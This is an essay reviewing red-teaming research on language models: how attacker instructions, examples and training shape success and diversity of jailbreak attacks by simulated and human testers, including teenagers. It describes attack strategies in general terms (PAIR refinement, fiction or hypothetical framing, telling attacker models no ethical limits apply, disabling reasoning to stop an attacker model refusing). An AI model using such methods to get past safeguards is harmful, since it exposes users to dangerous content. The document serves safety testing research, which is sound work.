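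| Activity guidelines | Forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethical limits | Kept from the original |
| Role | Attacking only, or separate attacking, judging and reporting roles | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no label afterwards, or a score fed back during the attack | Fixed |
| Structure | Free-form notes, or a compulsory format | Fixed |
| Resource limits | Thirty minutes to two weeks, with or without a cap on queries | Fixed |
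| Timing | Everyone together, or each tester alone at any hour | Fixed |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or appeals to AI safety; reward signals for software | Not applicable |

Human red-teamers usually receive a goal and some limits. In one exercise, security professionals could document that a destructive action was possible but were not allowed to carry it out. AI agents more often receive a role, such as expert red-teamer, and an assurance that no legal or ethical rules apply, because they may otherwise refuse. Many automated attackers also get a score after every attempt and use it to revise the next one, whereas people's attacks are usually judged afterwards.

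The review covers only what organisers published. Some withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. At live events, organisers may have explained things aloud that they left out of the final report.

### How the simulation worked

Feffer and colleagues chose five real sets of instructions, or templates, all written for people.

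| Template | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker exercise | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta's 2021 exercise on offensive language | 138 | No | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' study in Korea | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan's study of security professionals | 159 | No | No |
| The UK AI Security Institute's contest on AI agents | 373 | Yes | Yes |

A language model then rewrote each template to ask for a different harm. There were three domains of harm, each at three levels of specificity. The lowest level named only the domain, the middle level named a narrower harm within it, and the highest level added one particular request:

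- **Autonomy:** loss of control over one's decisions or work, then misuse of intellectual property, then a long passage from a particular novel
- **Physical harm:** injury or damage to property, then loss of life, then instructions for making a poison
- **Psychological harm:** damage to mental health, then self-harm, then a method of self-injury

Five templates, three domains and three levels make 45 sets of instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks for each set. The attacks did not work as written, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an established method in which the attacking model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target's replies. The targets were five open-weight models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

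This produced 22,500 attacks. The researchers dropped 1,688 of them (7.5 percent) because of faulty model responses, leaving 20,812 for analysis. If these faults were more common under some instructions than others, they could have shifted the success rates slightly.

A simple comparison of success rates would mix the effect of the instructions with other influences, such as how well defended each target is. Feffer and colleagues separated them with a mixed model, which has the form

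log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + instruction effects + target + template + domain

where *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The instruction effects are fixed amounts for specificity, length, examples and definitions. The last three terms raise or lower the result for each target, template and domain. The model assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates how wide each curve is. A wide curve for targets, for instance, means that success depends heavily on which target one attacks.

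All four instruction properties had statistically significant effects. Length had by far the strongest statistical support, and definitions only just passed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.042).

### Vague and specific requests

Overall success fell from the lowest to the middle level of specificity, then partly recovered at the highest.

| Domain | Least specific | Middle | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
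| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All domains | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The recovery comes from psychological harm alone. Averaging just the other two domains gives 16.9, 16.0 and 13.9 percent, a steady decline.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific request focuses the attacker's search, which helps or hurts the attack depending on how well the target guards against that harm. GLM-5.2, the most recent of the five targets, fits this explanation. When the instructions asked for physical harm in general, 13.9 percent of attacks against it succeeded, compared with 5.1 percent when they named loss of life and 5.3 percent when they named the poison. Other targets behaved differently. Against Mistral-Small, for example, the success rate of attacks for physical harm rose from 11.5 to 15.7 percent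 as the request became more specific.

The harm also differs across the three levels of specificity. In the autonomy domain, the attacker's goal under the least specific instructions was to make an AI system override a user's decisions, while under the most specific it was to make the system reproduce a copyrighted novel. A model may be better at refusing one of these than the other. Isolating the effect of specificity would require describing the same harm in more or less detail, or trying many harms at each level so that the differences between them average out.

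Some specific instructions also confused the attacker. One of the first drafts at the highest level of the autonomy domain asked for the first page of the US Constitution, which is in the public domain. Such an attack can fail to produce harm even if the target has no safeguards. Conversely, the judge counted an attack as successful when GLM-5.2 filled in a branding form with the name of an existing energy drink and described its logo. The success rate gives this the same weight as a failure involving self-harm, though an organiser who cared about self-harm would hardly consider the two equivalent.

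### Length, examples and definitions

Attacks succeeded 18.0 percent of the time under short instructions, 14.9 percent under medium ones and 19.2 percent under long ones. Short instructions may leave the attacker free to draw on its training, and long ones may give it enough context to build a persuasive story. Medium ones may restrict the attacker without helping it much. Feffer and colleagues illustrate the pattern with three attacks, but the instructions behind them differ in much more than length, because the short one came from the Korean template, the medium one from Gray Swan's and the long one from Anthropic's.

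Templates with examples had a success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. The difference was large for autonomy (25.3 against 12.9 percent) and physical harm (18.4 against 10.4), but small for psychological harm (20.7 against 19.1). Templates with definitions had a lower success rate than those without, at 15.1 percent compared with 18.7 percent. This difference was largest for psychological harm, and there was none for physical harm.

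Feffer and colleagues propose that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition draws attention to the harm and may provoke a refusal. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate their effects from those of other differences between the templates. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's had definitions. Meta's template also limited each message to 30 words and asked testers to avoid openly offensive wording. An attacker that follows these rules will struggle to set up an elaborate scenario, whether or not it has read a definition, and one first draft under this template was just "I'm feeling really maxed out."

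With only five templates, it would be weak evidence for the value of examples even if the two templates with examples ranked highest. If examples made no difference and the templates varied in effectiveness for unrelated reasons, those two would still rank highest one time in ten. Thousands of attacks per template make each template's success rate precise, but the comparison still has only five templates.

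The Korean template counts as having no examples, although the human testers also had the hint card. The rewritten versions that Feffer and colleagues print have only the bracketed words "Strategy Hint Card" in place of the card, so the simulation doesn't show what the card does, even for a language model.

### How much the choice of instructions matters

About 17 percent of all attacks succeeded. In the mixed model, a typical shift between targets (one standard deviation) multiplies the odds of success by 1.31, which raises that rate to about 21 percent. A typical shift between domains of harm multiplies the odds by 1.24 and raises the rate to about 20 percent. For templates, the multiplier is 1.16 and the rate rises to about 19 percent, but this reflects only the differences between templates that remain after adjusting for examples, definitions and length.

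From these figures, Feffer and colleagues conclude that the harm an organiser asks about matters nearly as much as the system under test. This holds for the five targets in the main experiment, which were all fairly easy to attack. When the researchers added a leading proprietary model, which they do not name, the multiplier for targets rose from 1.31 to 5.7. From the same 17 percent base, a shift of that size would raise the success rate to 54 percent or lower it to 3.5 percent. Choosing between a well-defended model and a poorly defended one would therefore change the success rate far more than choosing between domains.

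The multiplier for domains is also uncertain because it is estimated from only three domains. A standard deviation estimated from three values has a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Together, the four instruction properties explain about 6 percent of the variation in success on the scale the mixed model uses. Adding target, template and domain raises this to 10 percent, so whether a particular attack works depends mostly on other factors, such as the attack's wording.

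The *p*-values are probably too low as well. The researchers' formula has no term for the individual set of instructions, although 100 attacks written from the same set are likely to resemble one another. The effects of length and specificity rest on 45 sets of instructions, many of them close variants, rather than on 20,812 independent trials.

Feffer and colleagues also analysed the unnamed proprietary model on its own as a target. Definitions, specificity and examples had significant effects, but length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, did not (*p* = 0.33). In a second check, they replaced GLM-4.7-Flash with a version of the proprietary model as the writer of both instructions and attacks. Success rates rose, and length and specificity again had clear effects, but examples and definitions no longer did (*p* = 0.08 and 0.18). Examples and definitions became highly significant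 when the template term was removed from the formula. The result with the template term is safer to rely on, because without it the analysis attributes any other difference between the five templates to examples and definitions.

### From simulated attackers to people

An organiser might read these results as advice to give testers examples and leave out definitions. For human testers, that conclusion would be premature.

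Language models respond to instructions in ways that people do not. GLM-4.7-Flash refused to write attacks when the researchers let it reason first, so they switched its reasoning off. If a definition of self-harm makes such a model more cautious, the success rate will fall, but a human volunteer who reads the same definition may understand the task better. The model also had no memories of discrimination to draw on, did not get bored or upset, and did not need payment. One model wrote every attack in the main experiment, whereas 45 people would bring different backgrounds to the task even if it were badly worded.

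Feffer and colleagues measured the success of attacks but not their diversity, which is a more serious gap for anyone interested in the breadth of testing. Examples could raise the success rate by leading the attacker to write many versions of the same one. The simulation also assigned the harm in advance, so it does not show whether a broad instruction leads attackers to more kinds of harm than a narrow one. The researchers plan to share the attacks and replies on request, so someone could mask the goal of each attack and calculate the effective number of strategies under each of the 45 instructions. That would at least show whether examples narrow a language model's attacks, though experiments on human creativity are a better guide to how examples affect people.

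Feffer and colleagues warn that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants, and they hope theirs will prompt such studies. They also argue, for a reason that doesn't depend on the simulation, that organisers should publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions, because a low count of harms in some area may mean only that nobody asked testers to look there.

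### What happens when attackers learn from success

The simulated attackers were given different instructions but did not learn from earlier assignments. Other researchers have trained attacking models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes attacks, is rewarded when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. The reinforcement learning experiments measure how diverse the attacks are.

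In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to pursue any harmful goal a user describes. On the kinds of goal used in training, such as eliciting insults or threats, the best version succeeded 85 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training. On new goals, such as eliciting malicious code, its success rate rose from 21 to 29 percent, and another trained version reached 38 percent.

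Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity by the average similarity between the embeddings of successful attacks on the same goal. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained versions. Among the trained versions, however, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks. Training can thus reduce diversity somewhat without there being a general trade-off between diversity and success. The trained versions had practised against different models, and practising against a suitable model may have improved both.

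The loss may have been small because much of the variety came from the attacker's assignments. For each goal, the researchers asked a larger model for 100 specific examples and 20 ways of disguising a request, and every assignment paired one example with one disguise. The trained model usually followed these suggestions. STAR varied its human testers' assignments in a similar way.

Attackers that had to choose their own strategies lost much more diversity. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports three training runs in which the attacker received a harmful goal but no strategies or examples, and was rewarded only for success. The share of goals on which its first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4 percent to 58–85 percent, while the average distance between attacks on the same goal fell to 61–63 percent of its original value. Part of this decline reflects longer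 attacks, which tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the attackers kept about 70 percent of their original spread.

The mix of strategies changed too. Early in training, 53 percent of successful attacks were requests for the content in another format, such as a summary or a list, and 14 percent used fiction or a hypothetical. By the end, format requests had fallen to 16 percent, and fiction and hypotheticals had risen to 63 percent. The effective number of strategies, calculated from the shares of all seven types, fell from 3.8 to 3.0. The decline is milder than the change in the leading strategy suggests, partly because the figure pools three runs that ended with different mixes. In one run, 79 percent of the final successes used fiction or hypotheticals, compared with 32 percent in another.

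In two of the three runs, the diversity of attacks rose well above its starting level before falling with further training, so a short period of training can make attacks more varied.

One possible cause of the narrowing was that the target was also learning, which might have left the attacker with fewer strategies that worked. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training one attacker against a target that never changed. After 12 rounds, that attacker retained 50 percent of its original diversity, while an attacker facing a learning target retained 89 percent. By round 24, both retained 50 to 55 percent, so improving the target had only delayed the narrowing.

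The more likely cause is the reward. In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, even at the start of training, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success also worked 10 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest. Rewarding an attacker only for success therefore favors attacks similar to those that have already worked. Tava does not claim to have established a single cause, because each condition had only one run and no experiment changed the reward.

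The result also depends on how one measures diversity. When Tava compared attacks by the three-word sequences they shared, diversity hardly changed, because the attacks shared few of them even before training. This measure failed to detect that the attacks had become more alike. By the last few rounds against a learning target, 83 to 88 percent of attacks began with the same four words.

The obvious remedy is to reward diversity as well as success. Padmakumar and colleagues gave the attacker extra reward for writing attacks unlike a reference set from the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on goals the attacker had practised but raised it on new ones, and the successful attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. With the settings that had previously worked best, the same reward made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded. The researchers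 weighted the two rewards equally and lacked the computing power to try other balances.

Later work has had more success with rewards aimed at strategy. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that its diversity reward uncovered 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method. The choice of reward matters because, according to *PIPETTE* (2026), attackers can satisfy some diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies.

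## What training does to human testers

Reinforcement learning makes an attacking model repeat whatever has earned a reward. People choose their attacks for more varied reasons, but they also tend to return to an approach that worked or that someone has shown them. Teaching testers how to attack before they begin (methodology training) could therefore make their attacks more alike, as could building help into the task itself (scaffolding).

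Training makes attacks less diverse when testers copy the examples they see. If a lesson presents three prompts about gender bias in pictures of professionals, testers will probably write more prompts of that kind and have less time to try others. When all the testers see the same three prompts, the whole group shifts toward the same kind of attack.

But training can also broaden attacks. A beginner whose first attempts all fail may give up or keep rewording the same request. Learning one technique that works lets that person test the subjects they know about. A lesson can also introduce testers to a kind of harm they had never thought of as a fault. The same lesson can easily narrow some testers' attacks while broadening those of others.

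### Teenagers before and after a lesson

For *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), Solyst, Peng and colleagues ran two-hour workshops with 17 teenagers in a city on the US East Coast. Most were girls with some computing experience. The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, Google's image search, and Google's search suggestions. Breaking a system meant making it produce something that was wrong, that the tester disagreed with, or that could harm people. The researchers call this auditing, but it also fits the definition of red-teaming.

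After a first round of attacks, the teenagers had a 15-minute lesson on fairness in AI. They learned a definition of bias, considered how biased AI can harm people, and saw examples such as image results for "secretary" that mostly showed white women. They then attacked the same systems again for about half as long. The researchers sorted all the prompts by type.

| Type of prompt | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
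|---|---|---|
| Controversial topics | 28.9% | 14.1% |
| Creative scenarios | 20.2% | 14.1% |
| Fact checks | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Open-ended exploration | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Identity (such as race, gender or occupation) | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| Trends among teenagers | 10.5% | 7.8% |

The effective number of prompt types, calculated from these shares, fell from 5.6 to 4.4 out of six. The problems the teenagers found also became less varied. Harmful bias rose from 34.5 to 69.7 percent of the total, while misinformation fell from 40.0 to 22.7 percent.

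The percentages imply that the teenagers wrote 114 prompts before the lesson and 64 after it, and that identity prompts rose from 13 to 31 even though the second round was half as long. They wrote 33 prompts on other subjects in the second round, about a third fewer than the 50 or so expected at their earlier pace, seemingly because they gave more attention to identity.

In one of the two workshop groups, however, the lesson led the teenagers to test a new subject, identity bias. None of the nine had mentioned it when the researchers asked how AI could do harm, and none wrote a prompt about it in the first round. After the lesson, 36 percent of their prompts were about it. In the other group, the share rose from 23 to 68 percent, so the lesson mostly expanded a subject that the group was already testing. One participant there had mentioned biased pictures of CEOs at the start, an example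 the same researchers had shown her in another programme more than six months earlier.

In the first round, the teenagers drew on knowledge that the lesson didn't cover. One who crochets noticed that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches, and another saw that the image generator drew the wrong species of shark. Solyst and colleagues consider unexpected discoveries like these a main strength of young testers, and they warn that scaffolding may narrow their focus. A developer might still prefer the results of the second round, since racial stereotypes usually matter more than inaccurate details of this kind.

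In the last part of the workshop, the teenagers used a tool for comparing the pictures produced by two prompts. The researchers introduced it by comparing pictures of an American man with his car and an African man with his car. All 20 reports the teenagers then wrote were about identity. One boy, who had begun the workshop by asking for a picture of an evil robot taking over Antarctica, now compared an "African boat" with an "American boat". The researchers found the reasoning compelling in 18 of the reports. The teenagers were testing more carefully than before, but on a narrower range of subjects.

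Everyone took the lesson between the two rounds, so the study had no comparison group. The prompts could also have changed because the teenagers had practiced, were bored with the earlier topics, or guessed what the researchers wanted. The workshops took place within a week of the US presidential election, which inspired many of the controversial prompts, and the teenagers may have run out of political ideas. The lesson is still the most likely cause, because the increase was in the subject it taught, but the study doesn't show how much the prompts would have changed without it.

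### Worked examples in WeAudit

Adults also rely on examples. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a website they built to help ordinary users test image generators. They first watched 11 people test an image generator with the help of some examples. Ten had never used one before. Two of the 11 looked at only the first few examples and based most of their prompts on those. An industry practitioner told the researchers that a small, fixed set of examples had often led users to run similar tests.

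The finished website offers worked examples, each with an explanation of the harm and a suggestion to think of prompts related to one's own life. It also shows which topics other testers have reported. Forty-five students at a US university used the website to test the image generator Stable Diffusion and filed 164 reports. The main testing session took 40 minutes, after a 10-minute introduction, and the rest of the three-week study was for voluntary online discussion.

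The examples helped some students get started. Students took more than 12 minutes on average to file a first report, and one wrote that without the examples "I would not have known where to start". Students who viewed more examples also filed more reports per prompt, with a correlation of 0.77.

This correlation doesn't mean that the examples led students to new faults. Deng and colleagues observed that students who viewed many examples often submitted direct variations on them. One student opened an example that compared professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then immediately filed a report comparing professional and unprofessional headshots. The examples came from expert audits that had already found harm, so a close variation was likely to find harm too. Keen students may also have read more examples and found more faults without the examples helping them.

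The reports clustered around a few subjects. Of the 205 tags that students used to name the affected group, 37 percent were for race and 32 percent for gender. Of the 167 tags for the type of harm, 56 percent were for stereotyping. This clustering could have come from the examples, from the website's menu of tags, or from the image generator, if it fails most often on race and gender. The study can't separate these causes because every student had access to the examples.

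Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent clustering. The website drew from a pool of 50 examples, showed three at a time, and favoured topics the student had not yet reported. It also marked topics that testers had neglected. Twelve of the 45 students said that seeing other people's topics had encouraged them to explore neglected ones, and one looked for harms to disabled people as a result. But a large gap remained between popular and neglected topics.

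The website also let students compare outputs side by side, which helped them notice faults without suggesting a subject. One student saw nothing wrong with the generated pictures of Pakistani people until comparing them with pictures of Indian people, which were of much better quality. About 74 percent of the reports involved a comparison. Testers can apply this method to any groups they know about, so it is less likely than an example to narrow their choice of subject. It is less useful for finding harms other than unequal treatment, such as dangerous medical advice.

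### Practitioners with a taxonomy and with personas

Experienced testers can also get stuck. *PersonaTeaming* includes a study of 11 industry practitioners who already evaluated or red-teamed generative AI. They spent ten minutes altering three given prompts without help, then ten minutes using a tool that offered a taxonomy of risk categories and attack styles. In the last half hour, they wrote personas, short descriptions of real or imagined people, and an AI model rewrote the prompts to suit each persona. The practitioners could edit the results.

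All 11 said that the personas produced prompts they wouldn't have thought of. Several valued the tool's suggestions even when they didn't follow them, because the suggestions got them out of a repetitive pattern. Those who wrote a persona about themselves were more reluctant to escalate harmful content than those who wrote about a fictional person. Affected users often test as themselves, so they might hold back in the same way.

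It is unclear whether the personas made the practitioners' attacks more diverse, because the study reports no diversity score for them. The stages also ran in a fixed order, so the practitioners had already practised for twenty minutes and seen a list of attack styles before they wrote personas. The persona stage was three times as long as either of the others. *PersonaTeaming* acknowledges that order and type of support are confounded, and that the study can't separate the effects of practice and fatigue, which would push the results in opposite directions.

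The study's few statistics have a similar weakness. Practitioners who edited the generated prompts more often had more successful attacks (*r* = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (*r* = −0.68). Each edit creates another attack to try, so practitioners who edited more would tend to have more successes even if they learned nothing from editing.

Researchers usually deal with order effects by varying the order, so that half the participants use personas first. This doesn't work for a lesson, because people can't unlearn it before the next round. A trial of training therefore needs a separate group that does both rounds without the lesson. Ideally this group would have an unrelated lesson between rounds, to give it the same break. Neither the teenagers' workshop nor *PersonaTeaming* had such a group, and WeAudit recorded no testing without scaffolding.

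### Evidence of copying from other tasks

Crowdworkers who write questions for language datasets do work similar to writing attacks. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues compared the instructions for 14 such datasets with the questions that workers wrote. On average, 73 percent of the examples in the instructions followed one dominant wording, and so did about 61 percent of the collected questions. In one dataset, about 36 percent of the examples and about 59 percent of the workers' questions began with "What is the name".

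Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples, to test whether a wording might be common simply because it suits the task. For questions about how long events last, the dominant wording appeared in 68 percent of questions with examples and 38 percent without. For questions about whom or what a passage refers to, it appeared in 32 percent with examples and 8 percent without. Examples also reduced the number of different wordings from ten to four in the first task and from nine to five in the second.

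This test was small, but its writers were human, unlike Feffer and colleagues' simulated attackers. It is hard to apply to red-teaming mainly because it measured wording, and ten attacks that open with the same words can still expose ten different faults.

Experiments on design show people copying ideas as well as words. In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked designers to invent products such as a car-mounted bicycle rack and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws. Those who saw it tended to repeat its features, including ones that contradicted the brief, even when told to avoid those features. Researchers call this design fixation. In 1993, Smith, Ward and Schumacher reported similar conformity to examples when they asked people to invent toys and imaginary creatures.

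Some of the resemblance may be coincidence. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, a study of sixteen mechanical engineering students, considers whether such results reflect unconscious conformity or "sampling probability". If an example contains an idea that most people would have had anyway, many participants will seem to have copied it. Similarly, testers who use an obvious red-teaming strategy such as role-play after seeing it in training might have used it anyway.

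Fixation probably carries over only partly to red-teaming. *Idea fixation in design* points out that the early experiments mainly used pictures. A picture gives people many more details to copy than a written strategy does. Red-teamers also get a reply after each attempt, so they soon find out if a copied attack has failed, whereas a designer may never learn that a copied spout leaks. But if a copied attack works, the tester has a reason to use it again.

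The way organisers present a list of harms may matter as much as the examples on it. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) gave 42 postgraduate students in the UK a list of 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to design the app on paper. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw the features described as "ideas" that the system "might" include. The others saw the same features described as "requirements" that the system "shall" include. Two judges then rated the designs without knowing who had made them.

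Designs from the "ideas" group were more original (*p* = 0.004), and those from the "requirements" group were more practical (*p* = 0.018). The effect on originality was fairly large. In a random pair of designs, one from each group, the one based on ideas would be 49 percentage points more likely to get the higher originality rating than the lower. A second experiment, with 34 students in Finland, used requirements sorted by priority. Across the two experiments, designs based on requirements were less original and more practical on average.

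This suggests that a red-teaming list headed "harms you might look for" would constrain testers less than one headed "harms you must test". However, Mohanani and colleagues measured how original each design was, not how much the designs differed from one another, and a set of original designs could all be original in the same way.

Their review of earlier research also shows that designers who see good examples perform better than those who see flawed examples or none. Common examples cause more fixation than unusual ones, and mechanical engineers fixate more than industrial designers.

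### Free and scripted software testing

Software testers have long disagreed about how closely to follow a script. In test-case-based testing, testers write down the steps and expected results in advance. In exploratory testing, they plan each test based on the last result, much as a red-teamer adjusts the next message after reading the reply.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, compared the two approaches in 90-minute sessions with 24 practitioners and 46 students, half using each approach. The exploratory testers found significantly more defects, including more of varying types, severity and difficulty. Both groups filed similar numbers of false reports.

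Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013) got a different result in *Are Test Cases Needed*. Their 51 students tested a text editor and found about as many defects with either approach, though the exploratory approach took less effort. An earlier experiment with 79 students had found the same. The results may differ because the studies counted time differently. Afzal and colleagues gave both groups the same total time, so writing test cases left less time for testing. The 79 students wrote their test cases beforehand. Together, the results suggest that scripts take up testers' time but don't necessarily make them miss defects.

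The exploratory testers had training too, so these results are not a case against training. The students in both studies had learned standard techniques for designing tests, and Afzal and colleagues admitted only the top 65 percent of their course. The studies therefore compare two ways of using what people have learned. The comparison gives some support to teaching general techniques and then letting testers decide where to apply them.

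Exploratory testing may suit affected users. Itkonen notes in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing* that practitioners consider it an effective way to apply knowledge of the field where the software will be used. Practitioners surveyed for *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017) rated the more exploratory forms of testing as better at finding unknown defects, although these ratings were opinions, not counts of defects found.

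Itkonen and Mäntylä also describe a large company that had two days to test a web publishing system before launching it. Fourteen people, mainly end users, took two days of training in exploratory testing and then reported about 150 defects. The company postponed the launch and spent three months fixing the 65 most critical ones. No untrained group tested the same system, so the effect of the training is unknown, but a short general course evidently didn't prevent these users from finding many defects.

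Organisers can also give testers different things to look for. In perspective-based reading, a technique for inspecting software documents, one inspector reads as a user, another as a designer and a third as a tester. The hope is that people with different concerns will miss different faults. Juristo and colleagues concluded in a research review, cited by Itkonen and Mäntylä, that combining different testers reveals more faults than combining different techniques.

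This finding is a reason not to exaggerate the danger of narrowing, since people who learn the same technique evidently still find different faults. But software defects are easier to agree on than harms. Two testers can check a program against its specification, though they may disagree about whether a chatbot's joke is insulting.

### From one tester to a group

A lesson can help each tester and still reduce what the group finds. To see how, suppose a system has a fixed number of distinct harms, and let *pᵢ* be the chance that one tester finds harm *i*. The chance that all *N* testers miss it is (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*, so

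expected distinct harms = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*N*]

As an invented example, suppose there are 40 harms, and an untrained tester has a 5 percent chance of finding each one. A lesson raises the chance to 30 percent for ten of the harms, but lowers it to 1 percent for the other 30 because the tester gives them less attention. Whether the lesson helps a group find more harms then depends on the size of the group.

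| Number of testers | Distinct harms found, untrained | Distinct harms found, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 15.5 |

One trained tester finds more harms than one untrained tester. Trained and untrained groups find the same number at about six testers each, and in larger groups the untrained testers find more. Twenty trained testers find nearly all of the ten harms covered in their training, but only five or six of the other 30.

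Training raises the average number of successful finds by a group of twenty testers from 40 to 66, counting repeats, but the group finds ten fewer distinct harms. An organiser who counted only total finds would think the lesson had clearly succeeded.

Whether twenty trained testers do better than twenty untrained ones depends on how much the lesson reduces attention to other harms. The trained group would do better if the chance of finding each untaught harm fell only from 5 to 4 percent, and the two groups would break even at about 3.6 percent. In Solyst and colleagues' workshop, prompts on other subjects fell by about a third, which would mean a drop from 5 to 3.3 percent if finding a harm depends only on how often people look for it. That is close enough to break-even that either group could do better in practice.

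The effect of training also depends on how well beginners do without help. Suppose untrained testers rarely get past the system's safeguards, and each has only a 1 percent chance of finding each of the 40 harms. Together, twenty of them would find an average of 7.3 harms, and the same lesson would raise that to 15.5. Training is therefore more likely to help against a well-defended system, where each untrained tester finds almost nothing.

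The formula assumes that testers work independently. In the teenagers' workshop, one participant asked the image generator for a "future president", and the result prompted others nearby to try election topics. When testers influence one another like this, even an untrained group will find fewer distinct harms than the formula predicts.

### Training that leaves room for other attacks

Letting testers work freely before the lesson can limit copying, because they record the faults that occur to them before anyone suggests what to look for. In the worked example, if twenty testers spend half the session untrained and half trained, and halving the time halves the chance of finding each harm, they would find about 23.4 distinct harms. This is not far below the 25.7 of the untrained group, and each tester would find 2.6 instead of 2.0. The organiser can also see what people tried before the lesson.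 But beginners may fail repeatedly and lose interest, so the free session should probably be short.

Organisers can also teach different testers different things. Suppose four lessons each cover a different ten of the 40 harms, and five testers take each lesson. Together the twenty testers would find about 34.2 harms, more than either of the original groups. In a loose parallel, the automated part of *PersonaTeaming* added one fixed expert persona to an attacking program, which raised its success rate from 15 percent to between 21 and 26 percent but slightly lowered the diversity of its prompts. When the program instead generated a variety of expert personas, the success rate rose to 22 percent and diversity also increased. For crowdwork, Parmar and colleagues similarly recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples.

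However, this plan requires someone to know the harms in advance. If none of the four lessons covers a harm, the twenty trained testers have only an 18 percent chance of finding it, compared with 64 percent for twenty untrained testers. Affected users are valuable partly because they may report harms that nobody has listed, so an organiser might leave most of them untrained. In the original example, 17 untrained and three trained testers together would find 26.4 harms, slightly more than twenty untrained testers.

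Examples from unrelated subjects can show testers how a strategy works without suggesting what to attack. Kim and colleagues used such examples on their hint card in South Korea. These examples make it harder to copy a topic, but testers can still copy the strategy. It would therefore help to vary the strategies too and include some unusual ones. Organisers could also explain fixation to testers. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave 12 teams of master's students three of Jansson and Smith's design problems. Teams that had learned about fixation copied fewer elements of the example than the control group (*p* = 0.025). Such a lesson takes little effort to add, but the study was small, and Jansson and Smith's designers kept copying features they had been told to avoid.

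A lesson could also teach about harms instead of tricks. Affected users often know the relevant situations already but may not realise that an AI system's response in those situations counts as a fault. The group of teenagers who hadn't thought of identity bias needed this kind of help. But the lesson that helped them also focused their attention on one harm, so a better lesson would give similar time to several, such as bias, false information, bad advice and loss of privacy. It could end by asking each tester to add a harm from their own life that isn't on the list.

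Tricks for getting past safeguards are most useful when the system refuses obvious requests. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, testers usually succeeded with a single message, so teaching these tricks would have added little. But an untrained tester seeking dangerous instructions from a well-defended model may find nothing. An organiser can let a few untrained people try the system first, and teach the tricks only if most of them fail.

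## Consent and welfare when minors are the testers

Minors can rarely give legally valid consent to research on their own. An organiser who wants a 15-year-old to red-team a chatbot usually needs a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement, known as assent. Solyst and colleagues obtained both for their workshops and kept the task mild. Asking minors to test a chatbot on topics such as self-harm is much harder to justify, although its failures on those topics could hurt them most.

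Many minors already use AI chatbots, and the consequences can be grave. The *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, cites a survey in which 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used them. Solyst and colleagues mention a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a chatbot had reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

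Adults who test on teenagers' behalf may not write or think as teenagers do. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that some safety tests use AI-generated messages meant to sound like young users, but that the wording often resembles an adult's. Other tests treat reasonable questions as dangerous. One designed for classrooms flagged a question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party, which a teenager may have good reason to ask.

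### Should minors take part at all?

Supporters of including minors cite children's rights, what teenagers know and what they could learn. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard in matters that affect them. Teenagers know about trends, hobbies and school life, and those in Solyst and colleagues' workshops used this knowledge to find faults. The researchers suggest that testing AI could teach science as citizen science projects do, although they didn't measure learning with a test.

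Not all of these arguments require minors to carry out attacks. Teenagers can exercise their right to be heard by helping to decide what counts as harm, and a class can learn about biased AI from examples a teacher has chosen. Teenagers' knowledge is the best reason for hands-on testing, because they may think of a follow-up question that an adult would miss.

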